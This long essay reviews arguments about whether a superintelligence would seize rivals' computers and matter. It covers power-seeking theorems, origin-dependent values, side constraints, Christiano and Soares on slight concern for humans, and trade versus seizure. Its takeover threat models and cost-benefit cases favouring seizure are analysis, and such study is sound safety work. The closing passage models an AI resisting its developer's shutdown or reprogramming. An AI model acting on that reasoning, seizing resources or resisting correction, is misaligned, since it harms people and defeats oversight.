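The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares applies to any single agent that meets its conditions. It doesn't count reward functions, so the Dreamland objection and the one about shuffled values don't work against it. (Thorstad argues against their paper in a longer version of his own paper, available on request.) The bank example does bear on the theorem, because a person who would never rob a bank has a large Δ for the region that contains the bank, and so the theorem doesn't predict a robbery. To predict that a superintelligence would seize a rival's computers, we need a reason to think its Δ for them is small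 compared with what it could gain, and none of the theorems provides one.

### When near-absolute power is available

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. Tarsney agrees with Gallow and Thorstad (in an earlier version of his paper) that nobody had proved a satisfactory general claim. The earlier theorems make narrow assumptions about the environment, such as that it is divided into regions, or about goals, such as that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards.

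His agents face a finite sequence of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. A strategy gives each outcome some probability, and he calls this set of probabilities a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

He then considers a "random agent", which maximises expected utility using randomly generated utilities. The process that generates them must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible utilities, and practically never produce an agent that values every outcome equally. The table shows how a random agent chooses between two positions when one offers a wider range of lotteries than the other.

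| How the wider range compares with the narrower one | Chance that a random agent chooses the wider range |
|---|---|
| It includes every lottery in the narrower range, and more | Above 50% |
| It extends beyond the narrower range in every direction | 100% |
| It includes every lottery in the narrower range, and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | At least 50% |
| It extends beyond the narrower range in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | Above 50% |

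Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes. A choice between tea and coffee offers a wider range than cocoa alone, even though it doesn't include cocoa, because swapping the labels "tea" and "cocoa" turns it into a choice between cocoa and coffee.

Survival usually fits the first row of the table. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery available, while one that survives can get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. Money, energy and computing power could fit the second row if they help with every possible goal. Tarsney warns that this connection is weaker, because few real resources are so general.

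Gallow remarked that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything, its usefulness follows from the definition and isn't interesting. Tarsney admits that his first results are elementary but thinks they still matter. An agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some sacrifice or risk to get it. In the second row, every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes would accept some small risk to get such a position.

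These theorems are limited because real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8.3% each.

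| Agent | Expected utility if it rules out one outcome | Expected utility if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please mainly wants to guard against the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants to make the one good outcome more likely. We can't predict which position an agent would choose without knowing which kind it is. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that nearly all uses of matter are almost worthless by most plausible moral standards, a superintelligence with such values would be hard to please.

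The difficulty largely disappears if the agent has a chance at absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whether it is easy or hard to please. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good, because slightly narrowing the range of available lotteries reduces expected utility only slightly.

Suppose an agent's best possible outcome is worth 1, a failed attempt at power is worth 0, and making no attempt is worth 0.3. It should try for absolute power if its chance of success is above 30%. If it can expect 0.95 without trying, it should try only if the chance is above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects power-seeking unless the alternatives are already very good or the attempt would itself lose the agent a lot of value. In a world with many strong agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power, he thinks the thesis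 may predict fairly little.

Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and says their values may make them uninterested in power. But he argues that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

He also leaves open whether a power-seeking agent would try to take power from others. Suppose several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anything the others suggested. Each then has absolute power over the toppings without having to take power from the others. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one agent's power to get what it wants depends at least partly on the others being unable to stop it.

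A superintelligence in that situation would have a reason to prevent rival computers from interfering with its plans, and controlling those computers might be enough.

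## Values that depend on where matter came from or who holds it

A superintelligence might leave a rival's computer alone because of the computer's history or ownership. Premise 3 of the 1997 argument excludes this by assuming that the system's values depend on neither. A system that did care about them could have a large Δ for the region containing the computer, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem would then not imply that it takes anything.

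### Natural and unchanged systems

Sandberg asked what would happen if a superintelligence thought "natural" or "unchanged" systems were good, and pointed out that this view is already common in our culture. Such a superintelligence might want simple forms of life and their environments to exist alongside its own structures.

Valuing what is natural would protect different things from valuing what is unchanged. A system that values what is natural would spare a rainforest and possibly human brains, but a data centre isn't natural, and the system might even demolish it to let the forest grow back. A system that values what is unchanged would spare the data centre too, if it measures change from today rather than from before humans existed.

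Bostrom agreed that a superintelligence could have such values, presumably because they were prevalent in the culture that built it, but he thought somebody would have to add them explicitly. He also predicted that "sentimentality values", which depend on an object's historical origin or its association with a loved one, will become less prominent. He reasoned that people value some of these objects only for the feelings they produce, like the lost lover's curl of hair. Future minds could produce those feelings more efficiently by manipulating the brain directly, and would then have no use for the objects. He gave Mother Earth as an example of such an object.

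A desire for diamond has to come from somewhere, just as a concern for owners and origins does, but a designer who specifies "more diamond" gets indifference to owners and origins without asking for it. Premise 3 therefore holds by default for simple goals that somebody writes down. It less clearly holds by default for a system that learns its values from people, because the system could pick up a liking for old forests that nobody meant to add. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that AIs won't adopt preferences from whatever concepts they come across. They think that adopting preferences this way may be a human quirk that comes from peer pressure and our tribal ancestry.

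### Wanting the feeling and wanting the thing

Bostrom's prediction about sentimental values applies only to objects that someone values for their effects. Someone who wants the curl of hair itself wouldn't burn it for an injection that gave her the same nostalgia, however cheap the injection was.

The same goes for a superintelligence that wants a forest to exist whether or not anyone enjoys it. It would also have a reason not to remove this desire, because it might then cut the forest down, which is a bad result by its present values. Bostrom argued in 2012 that most agents have a reason to protect their final values from change.

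Some sentimental values probably would fade, and Bostrom claimed only that his explanation holds "at least in some cases". It works best for minds like ours, which have feelings about objects and can get those feelings in other ways. If a superintelligence had no such feelings but still cared where things came from, an easy way to produce nostalgia would not weaken its concern.

### Lincoln's pen

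Shelly Kagan argued in 1998 that an object's history can help make it valuable for its own sake. His example was the pen that Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen did its work long ago, but Kagan suggested that the world is still richer for its existence. Without its history, the pen would probably have no such value. Kagan was arguing against the view, held by many philosophers, that a thing's value for its own sake is the same as its intrinsic value, which depends only on its internal features. On that view, two identical pens must be equally valuable.

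Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, replies that the pen's value is derivative on Kagan's own account. Kagan says the pen is valuable because it was useful, and it was useful because what the signature brought about was valuable. The standard accounts of final value require that a thing's value not depend on the value of anything else. Tucker makes the same objection to the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. If she had been a villain, the dress would have a different value, so its value depends on the value of her life.

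He concludes that the pen and the dress have sentimental value, which he defines roughly as the capacity to evoke someone's feelings. Unlike final value, sentimental value is always value for a particular person.

Even if Tucker is right, this doesn't save premise 3. He asks what is good from an impartial point of view, and he criticises other philosophers for inferring what is valuable from what people value. But to predict what a superintelligence will do, we only need to know what it values. If its value function assigns high value to Lincoln's pen for its own sake, the system will protect the pen, even if the pen has no impartial value. Tucker also denies that sentimental value is instrumental, since a thing can have it without bringing about anything else worth having. So even objects that are sentimental in his sense are not automatically replaceable by an injection.

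Tucker admits in a footnote that his argument may not apply to another philosopher's example, a forest "untouched by human hands". The forest's value depends on nobody having done anything to it, so it is hard to say what other valuable thing that value derives from. Sandberg raised a similar case.

### Keeping what exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He argued that a person can value a thing not only for the amount or type of value in it, but also as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to them. He also argued that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

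Cohen imagined someone happily destroying a fine statue to make a somewhat better one. He thought this treats the first statue as a mere vessel for beauty. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, accepts that we should care about valuable things and not only about their value, but doubts that this rules out replacing them. Someone who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while acquiring another that is just as valuable doesn't obviously have more to regret than someone who swaps two useful objects.

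Nebel also thinks Cohen's principle covers too much. We have no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to keep a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one. He thinks we should destroy a fake second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* if that would bring back the lost original, even though the fake exists now and the original doesn't. The example of pleasure matters for hedonium because a hedonist AI that replaced a mild sensation with a stronger one wouldn't be making the mistake Cohen complained of.

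Nebel compares three versions of conservatism, which would protect different computers:

| Reason to preserve a thing | Whose version | When it would protect a rival's computer |
|---|---|---|
| It exists and is valuable for its own sake | Cohen | If the computer has such value |
| We value it, and it is worth valuing | Samuel Scheffler | If the superintelligence already values it |
| Things can be good or bad for it | Nebel | If it contains a mind with interests |

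A rack of chips that forecasts the weather would probably get no protection from any of these values. Human brains would be much better protected, at least under Cohen's and Nebel's versions.

Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) bases the bias on psychology instead. People become attached to things that are part of their lives, and severing an attachment is painful. This version is the most vulnerable to Bostrom's reply, because a superintelligence could presumably remove the attachment along with the pain. If the attachment belongs to the computer's owner, the argument also works only if the superintelligence cares about the owner's pain.

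None of this helps much unless the bias is strong. Cohen didn't claim that it is absolute. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how much weight it should have against other considerations. A system that kept an existing thing unless the replacement was more than ten times as valuable would spare most statues, but it wouldn't spare a rival's chips if it valued computing and could get 1,500 times as much of it from the same energy.

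### Same atoms, different past

If a system's values depend on where matter came from, the present arrangement of that matter isn't enough to determine its value. Suppose a system values a forest at 100 if it grew by itself, at 10 if somebody built it, and the same matter at 50 as diamond. One forest has grown undisturbed for a thousand years. Another is an atom-for-atom copy that a machine finished last week.

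| | Forest that grew by itself | Exact copy built last week |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 100 | 10 |
| Turn it into diamond | 50 | 50 |

The system should keep the first forest and convert the second. But a value function that takes only the forest's present micro-state as input has to give both forests the same number, so the system keeps both if that number is above 50 and converts both if it is below 50.

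If physics never destroys information, the complete state of the universe still contains the difference, for example in light that left the first forest centuries ago. But the difference lies outside the forest, and the system can't reach most of it.

For such values, the optimum has to be defined over whole histories, past and future. The system can't change the past, but it needs to know it. If h is the past and f is a possible future, the system looks for the f with the highest V(h, f). Two systems with the same values and identical surroundings can therefore have different best futures if their pasts differ.

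This weakens two earlier arguments for taking matter. A perfect scan preserves all the information in a computer, but a copy made from the scan has a different origin, so copying is no substitute for leaving the original intact. A system also can't use extra matter to make a second pen that Lincoln signed with. Extra matter would help it guard the pen but wouldn't give it more of what it values, so premise 2 fails here too.

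A system like this can still be an ordinary maximiser. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who always wants the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as a source of final value. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) similarly argues that our judgements about Cohen's own cases don't favour his thesis over standard theories of value. But it adds a case, Mirrored Histories, that does favour his thesis for people who share his attitude.

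### Respect and side constraints

Bostrom claimed that values are more likely to become real if a superintelligence holds them, but he allowed an exception for values that involve "respect for independent individuals". This exception concerns who holds matter. It makes sense because a system that wants a woman to run her own life can't achieve this by running her life for her, however well it does so.

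In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick contrasted two ways of respecting rights. An agent with a side constraint doesn't violate anyone's rights, even to prevent more violations by others. An agent can instead aim to minimise the total number of violations, whoever commits them. *Value Theory* (2014) gives a familiar example of a side constraint, that it is wrong to kill one innocent person intentionally even if this would save five.

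Suppose a rival is about to seize five computers, and the superintelligence can stop it only by seizing a sixth, whose owner has done nothing. A system that minimises seizures takes the sixth computer, because one is fewer than five, while a system with a side constraint against seizure leaves it alone. The constraint benefits the owner of the sixth computer but not the owners of the other five.

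The minimising system is also dangerous on a larger scale. If the world has a thousand computers and their owners would otherwise seize more than a thousand from one another over the next million years, the system does best by seizing them all now and keeping them. This kind of respect could therefore lead to the outcome Bostrom predicted for systems without it.

One could instead give the system a value function that penalises only its own seizures. This protects the sixth computer, but the system could still have reason to seize one computer now for spare parts if it discovered a fault that would otherwise make it seize five next year.

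| Rule | One seizure now stops a rival from making five | One seizure now stops the system from making five later |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise all seizures | Seizes | Seizes |
| Minimise its own seizures | Doesn't seize | Seizes |
| Never choose to seize | Doesn't seize | Doesn't seize |

The rule "never choose to seize" is simplest to treat as a limit on the actions a system may take, rather than as part of what it values. A strange enough value function over histories could also produce this behaviour, or any other. A diamond-maker with this limit could be indifferent to who owns carbon, which would make premise 3 true, and still leave every other computer alone. The argument would then fail because of how the system chooses, whatever its values, as it does with quantilizers.

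Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, noted that an AI could kill everyone without touching their bodies, by enclosing the Sun to collect its energy and letting the Earth freeze. A rule against taking matter that others hold would allow this unless it also covered their sunlight.

Risk makes constraints harder to define. Almost any engineering project has a tiny chance of wrecking somebody's computer, so a system that accepted no risk could do nothing. But if it accepted every risk below one in a million, it could take a billion such risks and wreck up to about a thousand computers.

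In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that a superintelligence with otherwise alien values would keep to a constraint when it had a chance to seize power, but still thinks that relying on this would be extremely dangerous.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's post that a superintelligence may not need strong respect for others to spare them. Soares had concluded that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them. He compared people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car replaced them. The remaining horses exist because some people like having them around.

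Christiano answered that complete indifference is a very strong assumption. He guessed that an AI could gain only about a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. If so, even a tiny preference for their survival would outweigh the gain, and the outcome would depend on whether the AI has one. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

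In the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Christiano added that people care a little about what other creatures want, even powerless ones. He meant that we care about actual cows getting what they want, not only about having nice-looking cows. Humans are the one example we have of highly intelligent minds, and they would give much more than a millionth of their resources to weak agents, so he thought it strange to be confident that AIs would give less than a trillionth. He also argued that the messier an AI's preferences are, the more likely at least one of them is kind.

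One example is weak evidence about minds in general, but Soares's side has no example of a superintelligence either. Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* argues that caring about others is useful among humans because they can recognise people who only pretend to care. This explains why human kindness survived, and it gives some reason to doubt that AIs would develop kindness by themselves. But human kindness evolved without anyone aiming for it, whereas AI developers can at least try to make AIs kind.

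Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly estimates an 85% chance that AIs which had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them for it. It gives a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Together, these estimates imply a chance of around 70% that the motivation exists and is enough. It might not be enough if the AIs were very impatient, were racing one another, or never acted on such a minor priority. A commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The gap between these guesses shows how little anyone knows about this.

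### What the concern would be for

Soares's main reply is that an AI could care slightly about people without wanting what they want. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop into creatures that understand friendship, because he cares about friendship too. An AI's concern for people would likewise compete with its other preferences. If the AI built an "optimized" imitation of humanity, Soares wouldn't count that as sparing humanity.

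Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to conservation. Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, they might remove mosquitoes that kill children and parasites that eat their hosts alive. Their online supplement also describes several ways in which an AI could try to give people what they want:

- It grants every wish, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
- It governs people for ever by the values of the 2020s.
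- It counts all animals nearly equally as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous.

Christiano thought this makes the target look narrower than it is. If someone tries to help creatures who can talk, and the creatures hate the proposed help, it is natural to try something else. Respecting what they want usually includes letting them run their own lives. Another commenter suggested that humans who meet aliens could leave them alone, and an AI that was unsure how to help people could do the same.

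This seems a good answer to the example about wishes, since an AI that cared about people at all would presumably notice that it was about to destroy them. It is a weaker answer to the example about fish, where Soares understands what the fish want but prefers to spend the money on something else. Slight concern is enough only if it is for these particular beings and what they want, so that replacing them with something better wouldn't satisfy it. Cohen described this attitude towards the statue.

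A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* doubted that the attitude would survive careful thought. They saw no reason to favour minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over possible minds that seem better, and expected an AI to reach a similar view. Christiano replied that this is a prediction about what people would want after long reflection, and he didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing beings. Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own reflection towards something recognisably kind.

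Someone else asked why slight kindness should be more likely than slight cruelty, such as enjoying the suffering of enemies. Christiano agreed that an AI might have preferences that conflict with ours. He claimed only that it would probably not be so indifferent that it would use people for their atoms.

Even an AI with the right kind of slight concern for people might do little to protect their property. The commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. This AI would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people, but it has no reason to give them more than they need to stay alive. Redwood Research points out that an AI with very little motivation to keep people alive might destroy the biosphere and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them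 as software. Redwood Research counts scanning as death if the person wouldn't accept it on reflection. If the person would accept it, the AI could respect their wishes and still take nearly all the matter they had owned.

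## Trade or seizure when the other side cannot resist

A superintelligence with no concern for the owners of other computers might still leave them their hardware if it gained more from trade than from seizure. Premise 5 of the 1997 argument rules this out, because it is the assumption that seizing the matter brings a net benefit even compared with trade. The premise is easiest to test if the superintelligence is certain to win a fight, because the risk of losing is a separate reason for restraint.

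Feynman complained that Bostrom seemed to ignore the possibility that trade could be more profitable than conquest, employment than enslavement, and symbiosis than extermination. He saw no reason why comparative advantage should stop applying when one party has vastly more material power than the other. Bostrom replied on 31 August 1997 with a quick cost-benefit analysis for a superintelligence deciding whether to destroy a "budding" rival that has refused a negotiated merger.

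| Entry | What it covers | Bostrom's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 1a | Resources tied up for a brief time during the attack | Negligible |
| Cost 1b | Damage that takes a little while to repair, if the rival is fairly advanced | Negligible |
| Cost 2 | Everything the rival would have produced and traded | Smaller than benefit 1 |
| Benefit 1 | Half the resources in the part of the universe that anyone will ever colonise | Huge |
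| Benefit 2 | No risk that the rival attacks later, so total safety until the superintelligence meets advanced extraterrestrials | Not needed for the result |

He thought only a balance of terror or specific, strong ethical motives could plausibly change the result.

Benefit 1 accounts for nearly all of the total, and that half of the universe is what the rival would get by expanding, not what it has now. A budding superintelligence may own one building full of chips. If it can't resist, the stronger system could forbid it to expand and leave it the building. MacAskill and Moorhouse think 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so half is 10 billion. If each has 100 billion stars like the Sun, even the entire Earth is only about 3 parts in 10²⁷ of that half by mass. Bostrom's analysis therefore gives the stronger system an enormous reason to confine its rival but only a tiny one to dismantle it.

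Confining the rival requires a guard, and destroying it once may use fewer resources than guarding it forever. But if guarding it takes few resources, the decision depends mostly on whether the rival's present hardware is more valuable as a trading partner or as raw material.

### What comparative advantage proves

Suppose a superintelligence wants two goods, X and Y, and values a unit of each equally. With one tonne of matter it can make 100 X or 100 Y a year. The other computer also has a tonne, but can make only 1 X or 4 Y.

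The superintelligence is better at making both X and Y, yet the two can still gain from trade. To make 1 X, the other computer gives up 4 Y, while the superintelligence gives up only 1 Y. So the other computer should make 4 Y and trade them for X. The lowest price it would accept for them is 1 X, which it could have made by itself. At that price, the superintelligence gives up 1 Y to make the X and receives 4 Y in return.

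| What the superintelligence does | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Leaves the other computer alone | 0 |
| Buys 4 Y for 2 X | 2 |
| Buys 4 Y for 1 X, the best possible price | 3 |
| Takes the tonne | 100, less the cost of taking it |

Feynman was right that trade remains worthwhile despite a vast difference in ability. But the principle of comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, not with taking the partner's inputs. Here seizure is better than the best possible trade unless it uses up more than 97 units a year. A takeover happens only once, while the tonne produces every year, so even if the takeover used up 1,000 units, the extra output would replace them in less than eleven years.

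If the other computer could make k units of Y instead of 4, trade would be worth at most k − 1 to the superintelligence. That is more than 100 only if k is above 101, so the partner must be better than the superintelligence at making Y from the same matter, which economists call an absolute advantage. If the partner has no such advantage, the superintelligence can take the tonne, make whatever the partner would have made and keep the price it would have paid. Bostrom gave the same reason for thinking that cost 2 is smaller than benefit 1.

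*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) illustrates the gains from trade with two countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and Sylvania needs 50. With trade they need 25 and 45, even though Freedonia is more productive at making both goods. Yudkowsky notes that the calculation assumes everybody's labour continues to exist. It doesn't guarantee that a horse's work will pay for its hay, or that Europeans would have become richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, since the land may have been worth more to them than the trade.

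Textbook examples also treat each country's workforce as fixed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *ai alignment through comparative advantage* objected that an AI has no fixed size. A person who wants to compute prime numbers can do only so much work in a day, so they gain by having somebody else grow the food. An AI with the same goal is short of matter, and it could use the matter its trading partner has to do more of the work itself.

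Feynman's argument partly holds if the superintelligence buys the matter. If seizing the tonne would use up 10 units of resources, both sides do better if the superintelligence pays 8 for it, because the owner is certain to lose the tonne anyway. But the other computer still ends up as raw material, and the price never has to exceed the resources that seizure would use up, which Bostrom considered negligible. The owner also has to trust the superintelligence to pay.

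### The minds of the conquered

On 3 September Finney argued that comparative advantage was irrelevant, because a conqueror absorbs the rival's resources. He conceded that it is usually better to trade with people than to enslave them, since slaves gain nothing from working hard and need close supervision. But he thought that with nanotechnology the conquered resources would be more like an extension of the conqueror's will. If the war had left only grey goo or ashes, the conqueror would build new minds there. Bostrom adopted this argument the next day as his answer to Feynman.

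Forste objected that the conqueror would still lose the rival's mind, which he thought mattered more in an information economy than it did when conquerors wanted land. He also feared that a war might prevent people from ever spreading into space, whereas trade might help them do so sooner.

In the example with X and Y, a superintelligence that loses the other mind forgoes only the 3 units a year it could have gained from trade. For Forste's objection to succeed, the mind must offer something more valuable than goods, such as discoveries. Suppose the superintelligence has 10,000 tonnes of matter and so makes a million units a year. A discovery that raises its output by 1% is worth 10,000 units a year, a hundred times what it could make from the discoverer's tonne. A very large superintelligence could therefore have more reason than a small one to spare a mind that produces good ideas, because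 the same percentage gain is worth more to it while the tonne is worth no more.

This argument protects only minds that will have ideas the superintelligence couldn't get with fewer resources by thinking for itself. It need only copy existing discoveries once, and if it had a good enough scan of a mind, it could run a copy on better hardware after seizing the original. Whether the argument protects people depends heavily on whether a superintelligence would be far better than they are at every cognitive task.

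The dispute returned to the Extropians list in August 1999. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, wrote that it was "religious faith" to expect superintelligences to do anything with humanity except grind it up for spare atoms. After somebody raised comparative advantage, *SI Comparative Advantage* (Bradbury, 1999) explained how it might apply to superintelligences in different parts of the galaxy. One might have a brighter star, more metals, less radiation or a central place in the communication network, and another several billion years of accumulated knowledge. Bradbury expected them to allocate resources by negotiation and contract. But a conqueror would acquire all of these advantages with the territory except the knowledge, which belongs to the mind, as in Forste's objection.

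### Whether a superintelligence needs a market

Forste also appealed to the Austrian school of economics, and he doubted that superintelligences would be able to "evade its dictates". He had given the argument in more detail on the list a year earlier. He wrote that a superintelligence by itself can only compute, so it would need a vast network of sensors and machinery to act on the world. Five billion people already had both. Their brains also contained local information about resources, which nobody could usefully extract except through market prices or perhaps by "uplifting" everyone (enhancing their minds). He concluded that a superintelligence would do better to cooperate with people. He suggested that anyone seriously worried that a superintelligence might find a flaw in this argument should look for the flaw before building a superintelligence.

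The argument comes from a debate about socialism. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that if the state owns all the factories and machines, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between a railway tunnel and a longer route around the mountain then can't tell which uses up less of what the rest of the economy needs. Friedrich Hayek added that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and everybody uses less of it, even if hardly anyone knows why it became scarce.

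Computers seemed to offer a solution. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide cybernetic network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and the CIA set up a task force in response. The economist Oskar Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, Shalizi (2012) estimated how much computation such a plan would require. The planner seeks the most valuable output that the available resources and technology allow. In the simplest version, where doubling all inputs doubles the output, the best methods with a guarantee take time growing roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to decide. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in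 one second.

But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in two places as two products. A thousand locations bring the number of quantities to 12 billion. The calculation then takes roughly a thousand years, which is 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long as before. Accepting a rougher plan saves very little time, and as far as anyone knows, computing the right prices is as hard as computing the plan. Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few passengers it has, and no general method can quickly solve large problems that include such costs.

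Shalizi's follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), stresses that these are difficulties of scale and not of principle, and that what people can plan will grow with computing power. If his desktop performed about 10¹¹ operations per second, the thousand-year calculation would need about 3 × 10²¹ operations. An Nvidia B200 chip could perform that many in 17 days, although this kind of calculation is hard to divide among a chip's many processors. A superintelligence would therefore probably have little difficulty computing the simplest version of the Soviet plan.

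Its own economy would be harder to plan. If both the number of quantities and the available computing power increase a thousandfold, the plan takes about 30 million times as long to compute. A superintelligence that kept growing would eventually have to give up on a single central plan, however good its computers were.

The superintelligence could then divide itself into parts that share its values, give each some resources and let them trade at internal prices. Bostrom suggested creating independent modules within a superintelligence, though his aim was diversity. Finney thought such a mind might give its parts some autonomy, as in Marvin Minsky's picture of the human mind as a society of interacting systems. Disputes among the parts over resources would be the closest it came to a slave rebellion.

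Shalizi's analysis supports this reply. He points out that if a planner splits the problem among processors that mostly ignore one another, each processor becomes very like a firm, and the state or the workers could own these firms. Even under capitalism, people do much of their coordination inside firms. Shalizi quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at the Earth through a telescope that reveals social structures. The visitor would see mainly large organisations, with market transactions as thin lines between them.

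Internal markets might work better for a superintelligence than for a socialist state. Mises expected state managers to be reckless with capital that wasn't their own, but the parts of a superintelligence would have no reason to be reckless if they wanted only what the whole wants. Shalizi thought human planners would be unable to decide or agree on how much each of millions of goods is worth, whereas a superintelligence already has a value function. The subtitle of Cosmos Institute's essay, "Even superintelligence needs a price", may well be true, but an internal price could be enough.

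Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among many people is a better reason for trade, at least early on. A new superintelligence would know less than local engineers about which mines flood and which machines break down, and buying from them may be the quickest way to benefit from what they know. But its own instruments could eventually replace much of this knowledge, and much of the rest is about how to serve human customers, which would be useless to a system that didn't want to serve them.

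Delegation, however, works only if the parts keep the same values. If their values diverge, as Bishop expected in a very large mind, the superintelligence will have created its own rivals, and outside traders may be no worse. Still, the Austrian argument doesn't show that independent owners are necessary. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, suggests that the planning debate has reopened partly because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that central planning is impossible in principle.

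### The asteroid belt and the Sun

Feynman accepted that nanotechnology makes conquest cheaper, but argued that it also makes conquest less profitable, because everything else gets cheaper too. His advice to a conqueror who wants natural resources was "Go to the asteroid belt!" For living space, he wrote that he would rather have his own O'Neill colony, a large artificial habitat in space, than scorched earth.

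This is a good reason not to conquer anybody for their products. But nanotechnology doesn't create matter, and Bostrom's superintelligence is short of matter. *On Eating the Sun* (2025), an essay on the Sun as material for computers, notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The Earth's mass is about three millionths of the Sun's. However, the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and lifting them out of its gravity takes a lot of energy. A system that needed rock and metal soon would find a large share of the convenient supply on Earth, which has about half the mass of the four inner planets and about 2,500 times the mass of the asteroid belt.

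The Earth's share of sunlight is much smaller, at about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky uses this figure to answer some advocates of faster AI development, who conclude that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with collectors. To leave a gap that keeps the Earth lit, it would have to give up that fraction of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault could easily afford to give you $77, but he won't do so unless he wants to.

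Yudkowsky compares trading with a superintelligence for sunlight to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. The sale works only if Arnault wants the Oreo that much and can't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to be able to use the sunlight to produce more of what the superintelligence values than it could produce with the same sunlight. This is the absolute advantage that the other computer lacks in the example with X and Y.

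One commenter objected to the comparison because Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.1% of his wealth. Another replied that he chooses the causes, such as rebuilding Notre-Dame, and that a superintelligence could have countless other possible beneficiaries, including earlier generations of AI. A third thought it unfair to compare keeping one's own sunlight with asking for a gift, and preferred to imagine that Arnault had seized a company that earned its founder $77 a year and that the founder asked for the same amount as a pension. Many people would find the pension much harder to refuse than a gift. But if the superintelligence doesn't care who held the sunlight before, this difference is irrelevant to it, and if it cares even slightly, premise 3 is already false.

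Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

A superintelligence might start with unoccupied rock, but as in the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, it would spare the Earth permanently only if taking it used more resources than it yielded. Lifting all of the Earth's matter out of its own gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, roughly a week of the Sun's output. That would be little energy for a system that had already surrounded the Sun.

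This also assumes that at least one superintelligence always has a use for more energy. Yudkowsky defends the assumption by imagining an AI that escapes to the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. He argues that the company that made it would consider it a failure and build another.

### Legal rights as a way to make trade pay

The most developed recent argument for trade is about AIs much weaker than Bostrom's. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company that finds its AI has the wrong goals has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, which gives the AI good reason to resist. The paper models this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best to disable it permanently, even though both would be better off with peace.

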